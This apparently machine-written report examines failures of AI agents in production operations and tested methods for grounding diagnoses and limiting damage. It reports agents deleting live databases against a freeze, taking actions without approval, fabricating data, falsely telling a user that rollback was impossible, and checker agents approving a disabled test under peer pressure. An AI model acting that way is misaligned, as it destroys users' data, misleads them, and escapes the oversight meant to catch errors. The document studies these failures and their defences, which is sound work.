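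These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Excessive permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says the late introduction of peer review is hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of user error. That criticism is a little unfair, since adding a reviewer is a sensible response to user error. The stronger objection is that a user's mistake and an agent's mistake can both contribute to one outage.

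Amazon's postmortem is internal, so outsiders don't know what problem Kiro was trying to solve or what kind of environment it thought it was working in. Rebuilding from scratch is a reasonable repair for a test system with nothing valuable in it, so one guess is that Kiro mistook a live system for a test system, as the other agents did. The incident is decent evidence of a destructive change made with too few checks, but only weak evidence of a false belief.

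A second outage is also in dispute. Employees said it involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon first told the newspaper that the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

### Replit's agent and the rollback that worked

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs the code. He had worked with the agent for nine days, and the app's database held contact details for executives, according to an interview with Replit's chief executive quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but SFist (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway. By Lemkin's account, it also fabricated reports and user data.

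According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent then falsely told him that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. For a while he repeated publicly that there was no way to roll back, but when he tried the rollback, it worked. The correct answer was in Replit's documentation, which, as quoted by The Stack, lists "any database changes" among the things a rollback restores.

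Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up the answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, it presented an unsupported claim as fact. The deletion caused the immediate damage, but following the agent's advice could have made that damage permanent. The software engineer Vanlightly points out that Lemkin got his data back by going against the advice.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production ones and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan.

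### Advice from an outdated page at Amazon

Amazon's online shop had several outages within a week in early March 2026. Amazon acknowledges that in one of them, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". This is the best-documented case of harmful advice, although Amazon does not disclose what the advice was or what the engineer changed.

An outdated belief can be harder to catch than an invented one. If the old page supported the advice, the advice was grounded, and an engineer who checked the page would have found text that agreed with it. Only the page's age or a comparison with the current system would have exposed the error. Somarouthu's team had similar trouble with an outdated line in its agent's reference documents. The tool may also have misread the page and drawn a conclusion it did not support, since the word "inferred" fits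 either case.

In the same statement, Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that allowed one team's mistake to spread too far. This treats the last safeguard that failed as the cause. Zhao and colleagues' definition allows for several root causes at once, so the outdated page and the unchecked advice can reasonably be called root causes too.

Amazon gives no figure for the damage. Business Insider, quoted in *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, reported that customers saw wrong delivery times on 2 March, which led to nearly 120,000 lost orders and roughly 1.6 million website errors. An internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the primary contributors. Since Amazon admits to only one incident involving AI tools, this is probably that incident.

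A nearly six-hour outage that month, which stopped customers from completing purchases, seems to be a different event. Amazon attributed it to a faulty software deployment, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The headline of Roytburg (2026), *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, attributes the shop's crashes in general to the wiki advice, but Amazon describes the outages as separate and unrelated, so this one should not count as harm from the advice.

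How much AI contributed to the wider run of outages is disputed. The Financial Times saw a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a "trend of incidents". Roytburg, citing the newspaper, writes that someone removed that reference before the meeting. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes extra approvals for critical code changes, but these seem to apply whether or not an engineer used AI, so that denial may be accurate.

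### A forum answer at Meta

In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they were not authorised to view. The Information first reported the incident, based on internal communications and an incident report. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

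The agent's only unauthorised act was to publish the answer, though both outlets call it "rogue". The exposure happened because a person believed the answer. Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that other checks by the engineer would have avoided the incident. Meta also says that nobody mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company found no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

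Of these incidents, this one most resembles the work of an operations agent that can only investigate. The agent read a question, analysed it and wrote an answer, and it contributed to the harm without needing access to the affected systems. A footer marked the post as automated, but it did not help anyone judge whether the advice was right. According to Meta, the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew the post was automated.

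Publishing the answer probably also removed a check, because the engineer who had asked for the analysis might have tested it or noticed a gap before passing it on. Meta has not disclosed the advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether the incorrect information was made up, out of date or an assumption.

### No clear case of sycophancy

None of the public accounts describes a person suggesting the false belief and an agent agreeing. In the Replit and PocketOS incidents, the agents broke explicit instructions, which is nearly the opposite of deferring to the user. Grigorev's case comes closest, because his setup mistake gave the agent a false belief about the system. But the mistake was a missing or wrong piece of configuration rather than an opinion he expressed, and the agent had no reason to know he was mistaken.

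People did defer to agents. The engineer at Amazon and the employee at Meta trusted an agent's answer more than they should have, and Lemkin did too for a time.

The absence of clear cases is weak evidence that sycophancy is rare in live operations, because published accounts seldom include the conversation that came before the damage. If an agent agrees with an engineer's wrong fix and the engineer applies it, the company will probably report this as user error and leave out the agent's agreement.

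### Agents' explanations of their own errors

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The agent answered that it had guessed instead of verifying, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing". According to Analytics India Magazine, Replit's agent likewise wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing an empty database and had assumed that its change would be safe.

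Such explanations are not evidence of what caused the error. When a user asks a language model why it ran a command, the model composes a reply from the text it can read, including the question, the commands, their results and any reasoning it wrote down earlier. It has no separate record of how it chose the command. An explanation that it guessed or panicked may fit the visible events well, but other explanations would fit them too, and the model cannot check which is true.

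The question also encouraged the agent to admit fault. Crane wanted to know why it had destroyed his data, and it had plainly broken its written rules. In the experiments by Mao and colleagues, agents often accepted blame for settings that were correct. An agent in this position would probably have admitted to guessing even if something else had led to the deletion. If there was any sycophancy in these incidents, it was most likely in the confessions.

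An investigator can still check parts of a confession against the trajectory. Crane's agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether environments shared the volume, and both statements can be checked against a list of its tool calls. Its claim that it believed the volume belonged only to staging is harder to verify. The evidence would be much stronger if the agent had stated this belief before the deletion. An investigator could also recreate the situation on a copy, label the volume "production" in half of the runs, and see whether the agent deletes it less often in those runs.

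Replit's agent shows why this caution is necessary. The agent that described its own panic also gave Lemkin the false account of the rollback. Analytics India Magazine repeated that account as fact, reporting that nobody could reverse the operation and that the agent's logs confirmed this. But The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of the details of the later incident, because some came from the chatbot.

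### What the public record leaves out

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker's involvement. Cyera sells security software, so it benefits from alarm about such cases. Even a perfect list would not give a failure rate, because nobody has published a count of the tasks those agents carried out. The 188 failures would be about one in 5,300 tasks if the total were a million, and one in 5.3 million if it were a billion.

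The cases that reach the public are also unusual. The press is more likely to cover a database that disappears in nine seconds than an engineer who spends 20 minutes on the wrong cause. Most near misses stay private too. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a code-review company, told Nolan about AI-generated code that looked valid but rested on faulty assumptions about the company's systems. Releasing it would have taken down the production database.

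Public incidents probably under-represent harm from an agent's wrong advice compared with harm from its wrong actions. If an agent deletes something, its command appears in the logs, but if a person deletes it on the agent's advice, the command in the logs is the person's. Investigators then learn about the agent only if the person mentions it or someone looks for its involvement. The public cases therefore can't show which kind of harm is more common.

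Many articles about the same incident can also give a false impression of independent confirmation. Coverage of the Meta incident relies largely on The Information's documents and Meta's statements. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* lists a single report and qualifies nearly every claim with "reportedly" or "allegedly". The witnesses also have their own interests, since a company that sells an agent and a customer who has lost data would each rather blame the other.

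People also damage live systems without using AI. Rosner-Uddin notes that an AWS outage in October 2025, which took ChatGPT and other services offline for 15 hours, was far more severe than the Kiro interruption. Amazon told the newspaper it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. Testing that claim would require comparing the share of changes that cause harm when people and agents do similar work on the same systems.

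## Tested methods for tying a diagnosis to its evidence

PocketOS's agent could have checked what the storage volume held before deleting it. Researchers have built comparable checks for diagnoses, meant to expose unsupported claims before an engineer or a program acts on them. Some defences against a mistaken user, such as listing rival causes, would also help here, but these checks mainly target errors the agent makes on its own. The researchers behind each method also tested it, so gains may well be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

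### DiagGuard: checks during the investigation

Lu and colleagues built DiagGuard from the failures they had catalogued, such as never checking a resource or giving up on a source after one empty result. It leaves the agent as it is and adds instructions and tools at three points:

1. **Before the investigation.** A part called the Verifier gives the agent a self-audit covering the evidence that agents often skip or misread.
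2. **Before the first query.** A part called the Grounder gives the agent a profile of the data it can search. An agent would otherwise see little more than the names of tables and columns. The profile draws on what the tables contain and points to kinds of evidence that agents tend to overlook.
3. **Before the final answer.** When the agent drafts a diagnosis, the Verifier makes it reconcile the draft with the evidence it has already gathered.

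In the checkout incident, the profile would show that the database has disk metrics, and the self-audit would prompt the agent to query them. If the agent's draft still blamed the release, the last check would require it to explain why the traces show requests waiting for the database. DiagGuard can run all of these steps without being given the correct diagnosis.

The researchers wrote the rules from failures on one application, the TrainTicket booking system, and then tested them unchanged on two others. The AIOps 2025 test has 400 incidents in an online shop, and the part of RCA100 they used has 57 faults in another demonstration application. Agents named the right service more often in all 14 combinations of test, agent and model. The table shows the gains for ten of them, in percentage points.

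| Test | Agent | Gain on Qwen | Gain on Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOps 2025 | ThinkDepth.ai | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| RCA100 | ThinkDepth.ai | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| RCA100 | OpsAgent | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| RCA100 | GoS | 10.5 | 15.8 |
| RCA100 | mABC | 21.1 | 35.1 |

With only 57 faults, the smallest gain is two more correct answers and the largest is 20. The largest gain went to an agent that had found only two of the 57 causes without help, so it had a lot of room to improve. Chance could explain some of the small gains, but it is unlikely to explain why all 14 combinations improved, even given that 12 of them were tested on the same faults.

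To measure each part alone, Lu and colleagues ran ThinkDepth.ai on Doubao five times over the AIOps 2025 incidents.

| Set-up | Right service | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 43.5% | $0.09 |
| With the Verifier | 47.6% | $0.17 |
| With the Grounder | 48.0% | $0.10 |
| With both | 52.5% | $0.16 |

Using both parts together gives roughly the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they correct different mistakes. The Grounder is the better value, costing about a cent per incident. Even with both parts, the agent named the wrong service in nearly half of the incidents.

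With DiagGuard, the share of RCA100 runs in which an agent abandoned a source after an error or empty result fell from 15.1% to 4.7%, and the share with an untested link between services fell from 57.3% to 44.7%. The share with misunderstood telemetry did not fall (11.8% before, 13.6% after). Lu and colleagues suggest that DiagGuard helps agents collect evidence but does not fully address how they interpret it.

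The DiagGuard tests used only Qwen and Doubao. A stronger model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 may gain less from DiagGuard, because it mostly failed by misreading evidence it already had.

DiagGuard's success also contrasts with the results of Kim and colleagues, whose agent acknowledged written warnings about common mistakes and then made the mistakes anyway. Unlike those warnings, DiagGuard repeats its check when the agent is about to answer, and it supplies facts about the data as well as advice. Either difference could explain why it succeeded. Comparing DiagGuard with a plain warning of similar length would help identify the reason, but the DiagGuard researchers did not do this.

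### Knowledge of the particular system

Some misreadings come from not knowing what is normal on a given system. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that blamed a network-error counter because it had jumped more than anything else, although that counter is always noisy under load. The cause was a container (a packaged program) that had run out of processor time, and its metric had moved much less in absolute terms. A general checklist would not show an agent which counters to distrust on a particular system.

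Human engineers make the same mistake. At a large cloud provider, an engineer saw a database's active sessions fall from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing it had not helped. Processor use on another container had risen from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting that container ended the incident. The engineer noted that session counts are unreliable on that system, and six days later went straight to the faulty container in a similar incident.

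The researchers' system, OpsHarness, automates this note-taking. It compares successful and failed investigations, turns the differences into short proposed lessons, and tests each one in an isolated copy before storing it. Each test has two checks, meant to reject lessons that fit only the incident they came from and lessons that make other diagnoses worse. On average over four models, OpsHarness got the first answer right in 59.0% of cases, compared with 36.1% for the same models in an ordinary coding agent such as Codex.

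Such a trial goes further than the format check on Kiro's stored lessons because it can show whether a lesson improves diagnoses. Its results are only as reliable as the record of which past diagnoses were right. If a team had recorded the release as the cause of the checkout incident, a lesson to suspect releases first would pass.

### GSAR: a score for the finished report

Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes a check on the report instead of the investigation. Kamelhar works at Oracle and designed the method for systems in which several agents investigate an incident and one writes it up. It has four steps:

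1. A language model acting as judge splits the report into single claims and compares each with the raw results of the agents' queries.
2. It puts each claim in one of four classes. A *grounded* claim has support in the evidence, an *ungrounded* claim has none, and a *contradicted* claim conflicts with it. A *complementary* claim offers another valid explanation that does not conflict with the rest.
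3. It labels the type of evidence behind each claim, and software looks up a weight. A claim taken directly from a query result counts 1, a complementary finding 0.85, a claim based on something being absent 0.70, and an inference 0.60.
4. Software computes a score and chooses what happens next.

Let G, U, X and K be the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary claims. The score is

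S = (G + K) / (G + K + U + ρX)

where ρ, set to 0.5 by default, controls how much contradicted claims count. If S is at least 0.80, the report goes out. Between 0.65 and 0.80, a model rewrites the report without making new queries. Below 0.65, the agents investigate again, by default at most twice. If the score is still too low after that, the report goes out with a mark saying that it is degraded.

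Suppose an agent that never looked at the database makes three claims about the checkout incident. "Checkout slowed at 14:00" and "the release went out at 13:58" both come from query results, so G = 2. "The release caused the slowdown" is an unsupported inference, so U = 0.6. The first row of the table gives the score for these three claims, and each other row adds one claim to them.

| Report | Calculation | Score | Action |
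|---|---|---|---|
| The three claims | 2 / 2.6 | 0.77 | Rewrite |
| Adds "the database was healthy", which a disk metric contradicts | 2 / 2.9 | 0.69 | Rewrite |
| Adds "checkout runs on three servers", which is true | 3 / 3.6 | 0.83 | Accept |
| Adds "a network fault is also plausible", judged complementary | 2.85 / 3.45 | 0.83 | Accept |

The method partly works in the first row. The judge detects that nothing supports the causal claim, and a rewrite would soften or remove it. But a rewrite runs no queries, so it cannot find the full disk. The judge can list gaps in the investigation, but they don't affect the score. The method can therefore soften the wording of an anchored diagnosis without correcting the anchoring.

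The last two rows are more worrying. Because the score is a weighted average, adding one irrelevant fact or one speculative alternative is enough to raise a report with a false cause above the threshold. A long report full of accurate measurements could easily pass with a wrong conclusion. A team could avoid this by requiring support for the causal claim itself, whatever the average.

Because ρ cannot exceed 1, a contradicted claim also never lowers the score more than an unsupported claim of the same type, and at ρ = 0.5 it lowers the score less. If nobody had retrieved the disk metric in the second row, "the database was healthy" would be unsupported instead of contradicted, and the score would be 2 / 3.2 = 0.63, low enough to trigger a new investigation. This makes some sense for choosing an action, since a team that already holds the contradicting evidence can just rewrite the report.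 But it makes the score a poor guide to whether an engineer should believe the report.

The hard part of the judge's job is deciding whether the evidence supports a causal claim. A checklist in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* would make that decision more explicit. GPT-5 used it to label weak evidence by checking six things: timing, frequency, a mechanism linking cause and effect, whether the evidence distinguishes this cause from others, the source of the evidence, and whether it is detailed enough for the claim. For example, the claim "The release caused the slowdown" passes on timing because the release came first. It fails on mechanism because no trace shows slow code in the new version, and it also fails because the evidence doesn't rule out other causes. The Waterloo researchers used the checklist to label errors afterward and did not test whether it prevents them.

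### How GSAR performed

Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, a public collection of short factual claims paired with sentences from Wikipedia, rather than on incidents. In the most demanding test, a model wrote summaries of 200 claims under instructions to include at least one confident statement that the evidence did not support. GSAR accepted 135 of the 200 summaries with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 24 with Claude Opus 4.7. A threshold of 0.80 is therefore much stricter with Claude Opus 4.7, and a team that changes its judge has to set the threshold again.

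Two existing tools caught more contradictions than GSAR in a test on 200 claims of the same kind. HHEM, a small classifier from the company Vectara, caught all of them, though Vectara had trained it on FEVER. RAGAS, a measure that also uses a language model as judge, caught 63%. GSAR put between 6% and 31% in its contradicted class. Kamelhar points out that this comparison is uneven, because GSAR can also class a false claim as ungrounded, while any low score from the other tools counts as a catch. He presents GSAR's advantage as its choice of action after scoring. The published results show how often GSAR chose each action, but not whether the rewritten reports were more accurate.

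He also compared the scores with a separate model's ratings. On single claims the two agreed moderately, with a rank correlation of +0.53 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). With a different prompt for the rating model, the correlation fell to +0.25. On the deliberately flawed summaries it was about −0.25, so summaries the model rated worse tended to get slightly higher scores. With 50 summaries the true correlation could be zero, but the score would still be useless on the reports where a team most needs it.

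Part of the explanation is that GPT-5.4 often treated "the passages do not mention this" as good supporting evidence, even in summaries that also contained fabrications. The equivalent in an incident is "the log shows no disk errors", which means little if the agent searched the wrong time range. Kamelhar suggests giving such evidence less weight or using a stricter judge.

When a login to the model service changed partway through one day of the study, four runs silently switched to a simple rule-based judge. Their identical results looked like agreement between different models until Kamelhar inspected the individual records. A company that relies on an automatic judge would also need an alarm for failures in the judge itself.

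### The Jev pipeline: choosing instead of writing

A model that writes freely can invent a log entry. The SREGym team removed that possibility by building a diagnosis pipeline around Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers a question only by picking one of the options supplied with it. Su and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Ordinary software reads the cluster's settings, events, recent logs and resource use, groups them by component, and summarises the signs of failure.
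2. Jev picks the component most likely to be the source.
3. The software gathers more detail on that component as a numbered list of observations.
4. Jev decides whether the component is the origin, a victim or unrelated, and picks the observation that best supports its answer.
5. If the component is a victim, the software moves to something it depends on. If the evidence does not support the hypothesis, it tries another candidate. Otherwise it fills in a report.

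In the checkout incident, Jev would probably pick the checkout service first and then label it a victim. The software would then move on to the database, where the observations might include the full disk.

In one of the team's tests, a program kept running out of memory because each new copy received a sixteenth of the memory specified in its template. An admission webhook, a Kubernetes hook that can change a program's settings as it starts, was lowering the limit. The software found the mismatch and the one webhook that matched the program, and Jev picked the observation containing both facts from among 26. The report then correctly stated that the webhook rewrites the limit, but the observation showed only that the limit was wrong and that the webhook applied to this program. The causal claim came from the software's report template, so closed choices move the risk of an unsupported causal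 claim to the template without removing it.

The pipeline tried to diagnose each of 21 faults five times. GPT-6 Astra graded the reports with SREGym's nine questions, and 80 of the 105 diagnoses passed. The median time was 14.6 seconds, and Jev's answers cost about 15 cents in total.

The pipeline diagnosed 16 faults correctly in all five attempts and the other five incorrectly in all five. The repeats therefore add little information, and the result is closer to 16 out of 21 than to 80 out of 105, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 55% to 89%. Repeating the run also would not have warned an engineer of a failure, because all five diagnoses of each failed fault were wrong.

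Some other methods aim for consistency. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), for example, uses a graph to guide the model's search, and reports better accuracy and run-to-run consistency than a plain agent loop on ITBench tasks. Its largest reported gain, sevenfold on average, is on a measure based on the majority answer of several runs. Consistency is useful because an engineer can't plan around a tool whose answers change between runs. But a tool can also be consistently wrong, as Jev's five repeated failures show, so a team has to measure accuracy separately.

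A wrong diagnosis can enter such a pipeline at several points. The software may not collect the decisive fact, the options may not include the true cause, or Jev may pick the wrong option. For instance, the collector reads only recent logs, so it might miss the database's first "no space left" entry if that came long before the alarm. Jev would then have no right choice among the remaining observations.

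Closed choices also limit what a diagnosis can express. The pipeline examines one candidate at a time, which makes it hard to report two faults that cause an outage only in combination. The report cannot include a kind of fault that is missing from the list, and a model can answer "unknown" only if the list offers that option. All 105 runs submitted a diagnosis, including the 25 that failed.

### Making "unknown" a possible answer

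Forcing agents to answer also causes problems outside computer operations. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes agents that had to answer yes or no to questions about world events. When they had substantial evidence but lacked the decisive item, they gave confident wrong answers. In other cases they recognised that they had only forecasts, not results, but still had to choose a side. The paper proposes, but does not test, letting agents abstain and having a person take over when most of them do.

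Developers usually add abstention by setting a confidence threshold. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies this method to scientific claims, with a system that answers if its confidence is at least τ and abstains otherwise. Raising τ lowers coverage, the share of cases that get an answer, and should also lower risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. An invented example with 100 incidents shows the trade-off.

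| Confidence required | Diagnoses given | Wrong diagnoses | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 100% | 30% |
| 70% | 70 | 12 | 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 40 | 2 | 40% | 5% |

The risk falls in this way only if higher confidence goes with better diagnoses. Calibration is a stronger requirement. In a calibrated system, about 80% of the diagnoses given with 80% confidence are correct. *Knowing When Not to Answer* computes confidence by splitting a claim into conditions, subtracting the evidence against each from the evidence for it, and taking the largest margin, in either direction, among the critical conditions. This could be dangerous for a diagnosis. Suppose blaming a release requires that it came before the requests slowed and that it caused the slowdown. If the first condition is certain, confidence would be high even though nobody had tested the second. Basing confidence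 on the weakest condition would be safer.

Measurements on diagnosis tasks are scarce. The models in CloudIR-Bench rarely declined to name a cause, and ARGUS did not check its confidence label against accuracy. GSAR's judge can abstain, which sends the agents back to investigate, but Kamelhar did not test it on incidents. On this evidence, an engineer has no basis for reading "confidence: 0.9" as a 90% chance that a diagnosis is right.

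Scoring rules are one reason for the gap. *Diviner* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in large infrastructure, cites research showing that accuracy-based scores can reward guessing. Under ITBench-AA's rule, for instance, an agent loses nothing by guessing instead of admitting ignorance. A benchmark could give 1 for a right cause, 0 for "unknown" and −c for a wrong one. An agent that is right with probability p then expects p − c(1 − p) from answering, so answering pays only when

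p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong diagnosis does three times as much harm as a right one does good, c is 3 and the agent should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. A team could choose c based on how much time its engineers lose when they follow a wrong diagnosis.

### Cases whose right answer is "unknown"

To test abstention, a benchmark needs cases that no agent could solve from the evidence it has. The easiest way to make one is to remove or damage the decisive evidence in a solved incident. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which covers agents in general, gives rules for what should count as abstaining in such cases. The table applies these rules to the checkout incident.

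| Change to the evidence | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | The database's disk is full | "Unknown" |
| Agent has no tool for reading the database | Requests wait for the database, and it cannot examine why | Blames the release without mentioning the missing tool |
| Every query to the database's telemetry fails | Reports the failure and marks which conclusions it could not verify | Treats the failure as a sign that the database is healthy |
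| Disk metric shows 100% but another tool shows free space | Reports that the two sources disagree | Silently picks one |

The third row shows a common trap. *Diviner* stresses that a timeout, a refused request, a partial response or the wrong time range is not evidence that a symptom is absent, and recommends that ordinary software, not the model, control what counts as evidence. The agent may still use other evidence. If the disk metric fails but the log contains "no space left", a full disk is still a good diagnosis, so the test designer has to remove both the metric and the log message.

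The first row is as important as the others because an agent that always answered "unknown" would get the other three right. Each damaged case should therefore be paired with its intact version, and the results should report separately how often the agent names a wrong cause in unsolvable cases and how often it abstains in solvable ones.

Partial answers deserve credit too. A diagnosis such as "the requests are waiting for the database" doesn't name the root cause, but it directs the engineer to the right place. *Diviner* recommends judging an agent by whether it found the exact cause, narrowed the investigation usefully, and supported its claims, using only information available at the time of the incident. The last condition is easy to break because write-ups often include facts the team learned days later.

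### Whether a second model catches the first one's errors

GSAR and several of the systems that companies run rely on one model to check another's work, but the checker may make the same mistakes. Suppose 30 of 100 diagnoses are wrong, and a checker rejects 80% of wrong diagnoses and 10% of right ones. It would let through 6 wrong and 63 right, so about 9% of the accepted diagnoses would be wrong. Now suppose 20 of the 30 errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, so it approves all 20 and rejects 80% of the other 10. It would let through 22 wrong diagnoses, or about 26% of those accepted, which is only slightly better than the 30% with no checker. Testing the checker on randomly planted errors could miss this problem.

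The evidence for the objection is mixed. DiagGuard's Verifier makes the same model check its own work, and alone it raised accuracy by 4.1 points, so checking can help even with a shared model. The Verifier's runs were also longer, averaging 19 rounds of queries instead of 14, so the agent was often looking at new evidence as well as rereading its draft. That fits *Diviner*'s warning, based on earlier research, that self-correction without new outside evidence can reduce accuracy. But DiagGuard failed to reduce errors from misunderstood telemetry, the kind that a model would be most likely to repeat on a second reading.

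Kamelhar recommends using a different model as judge because a model that checks its own work has the same blind spots it had when producing it. His data show that judges differ widely in strictness, but he did not compare a model judging its own reports with one judging another's. A stricter judge is not necessarily better, since it may reject good reports as readily as bad ones.

Checking can also fail when an agent could find an error but doesn't look for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on two programming tasks and ten consulting proposals. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model as the single agent. The team's program caught a smaller share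 of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about one with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers attribute much of that gap to diffusion of responsibility. Shared blind spots can't explain it, because the single agent had the same ones. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the whole program was safe, and when they did see a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's. The result applies to diagnosis only by analogy. The sepsis task also set safety and cost goals that no program could meet at once, so part of the gap may reflect a different compromise rather than an overlooked error. Still, a group of agents that each read one kind of telemetry has the same structure, and each can report accurately on its own part without any of them checking whether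 the release explains the full disk.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether they were separate agents, the other programmers or the manager. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down what the whole system had to achieve and to make one agent responsible for meeting those goals, with permission to change anyone's work. For a diagnosis, the equivalent would be to make one agent responsible for the final stated cause and let it rerun any query, instead of adding a reviewer who only reads the summary. Nobody seems to have tried this on incidents.

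A larger team can also make a checker less reliable. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), models had to inspect the logs of up to 16 teammates for misconduct. One model, Argon, wrongly reported that all was well in 6% of runs with 16 teammates, while two others, Astra and Sol, opened every log in every run. In another experiment, a teammate asked Claude Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required software test. It approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked and in 43% to 48% when four or more supported the request, although their support added no evidence that the test was unnecessary. If agreement sways a checker of diagnoses in the same way, the checker should see the claim and the telemetry before it sees how many other agents have endorsed the claim.

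## Limits on what an agent may do when it is wrong

None of these checks makes an agent's diagnoses reliable enough to act on every time. A company that lets an agent make repairs therefore has to assume some diagnoses will be wrong and limit the damage they can do. The table lists the usual restrictions. The last column shows how each would apply if an agent in the checkout incident wrongly blamed the 13:58 release and tried to undo it.

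| Restriction | How it works | Effect on the mistaken rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent can query the system but not change it | The agent can only recommend it |
| Narrow credentials | The agent's login covers certain operations on certain resources | Blocks it only if the login excludes checkout releases |
| Human approval | The agent waits until a person accepts the change | Blocks it if the person notices the error |
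| Fix as a code change | The agent proposes an edit, which a developer reviews before it takes effect | Blocks it if the developer notices the error |
| Trial run | Software predicts what a change would do without making it | Predicts a clean rollback, so lets it through |
| Reversible actions first | The agent tries steps the team can undo before steps it can't | Lets it through, because the team can release again |
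| Cap on each action | One change can affect only part of the system | Confines it to, say, one of three servers |
| Autonomy by task | The agent acts alone only on tasks it has a good record on | Lets it through if past rollbacks went well |

Only human approval and code review check the diagnosis. The other restrictions limit what the agent can do, and they may not stop it from undoing a release because of a wrong diagnosis, since undoing a release is a routine action. These restrictions would help more with mistakes like the one at PocketOS, where the agent misjudged what it was about to delete.

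A cap can also expose a false diagnosis. If the agent undoes the release on only one of three checkout servers, that server restarts and looks healthy for a few minutes. If the agent waits long enough, it will see requests start to hang there as they do on the other two, which shows that the old version fails as well.

### What read-only access leaves open

AWS sells an operations agent called DevOps Agent, or AWS Ops Agent in its newest documentation. According to an earlier AWS security page, the agent's tools could not change a customer's resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases. This limit was partly meant to stop instructions planted in a log from altering the system. AWS also advises customers to give the agent read-only permissions, limited to particular resources where possible.

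Read-only access doesn't stop a person from acting on an agent's wrong diagnosis, as an employee at Meta did with an agent's advice. The engineer in the checkout incident could undo the release herself, and her login probably allows far more than the agent's would.

Placing the limits in the tools instead of the agent closes part of this gap. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a control at Google that checks for spare capacity before anyone moves traffic away from a group of machines. It applies the same checks to people and agents, so an engineer acting on bad advice would face the same limits as the agent. But the checks would not stop her from undoing a harmless release.

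### When an automatic repair is worth the risk

Suppose an action is right with probability p. If it is right, it saves G minutes compared with leaving the incident to an engineer, and if it is wrong, it costs L extra minutes. The expected gain is

pG − (1 − p)L

which is positive when

p > L / (G + L)

This is the earlier rule for choosing between an answer and "unknown", with the harm measured in minutes. If a correct rollback saves 30 minutes and a wrong one wastes 60, rolling back saves time on average when p, the probability that the rollback is correct, is above 60/90, or two-thirds.

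Suppose the agent is considering restarting the database instead. A correct restart would also save 30 minutes, but in the checkout incident a restart would erase the orders waiting in the database's memory. If staff needed 3,000 minutes (50 hours) to reconstruct those orders, the threshold would be 3,000/3,030, or about 99%.

| Chance that the action is right | Average gain if an error costs 60 minutes | Average gain if an error costs 3,000 minutes |
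|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 minutes | −879 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes | −576 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | −273 minutes |
| 99% | 29 minutes | −0.3 minutes |

An agent that is right 80% of the time loses 576 minutes on average when it takes the irreversible action. Raising its accuracy to 90% halves the loss but doesn't remove it. If its accuracy stays at 80% but the action is made reversible, so that an error loses only 60 minutes, the agent gains 12 minutes on average. For example, saving the database's waiting orders to a second disk before a restart could help more than a better model would.

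Reversibility also affects how soon a team can justify letting the agent act alone. Eight correct rollbacks in a row are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is above two-thirds. Showing that it is above 99% would take about 300 in a row. A team with two suitable incidents a month would need more than 12 years to collect them, and its system would have changed many times by then.

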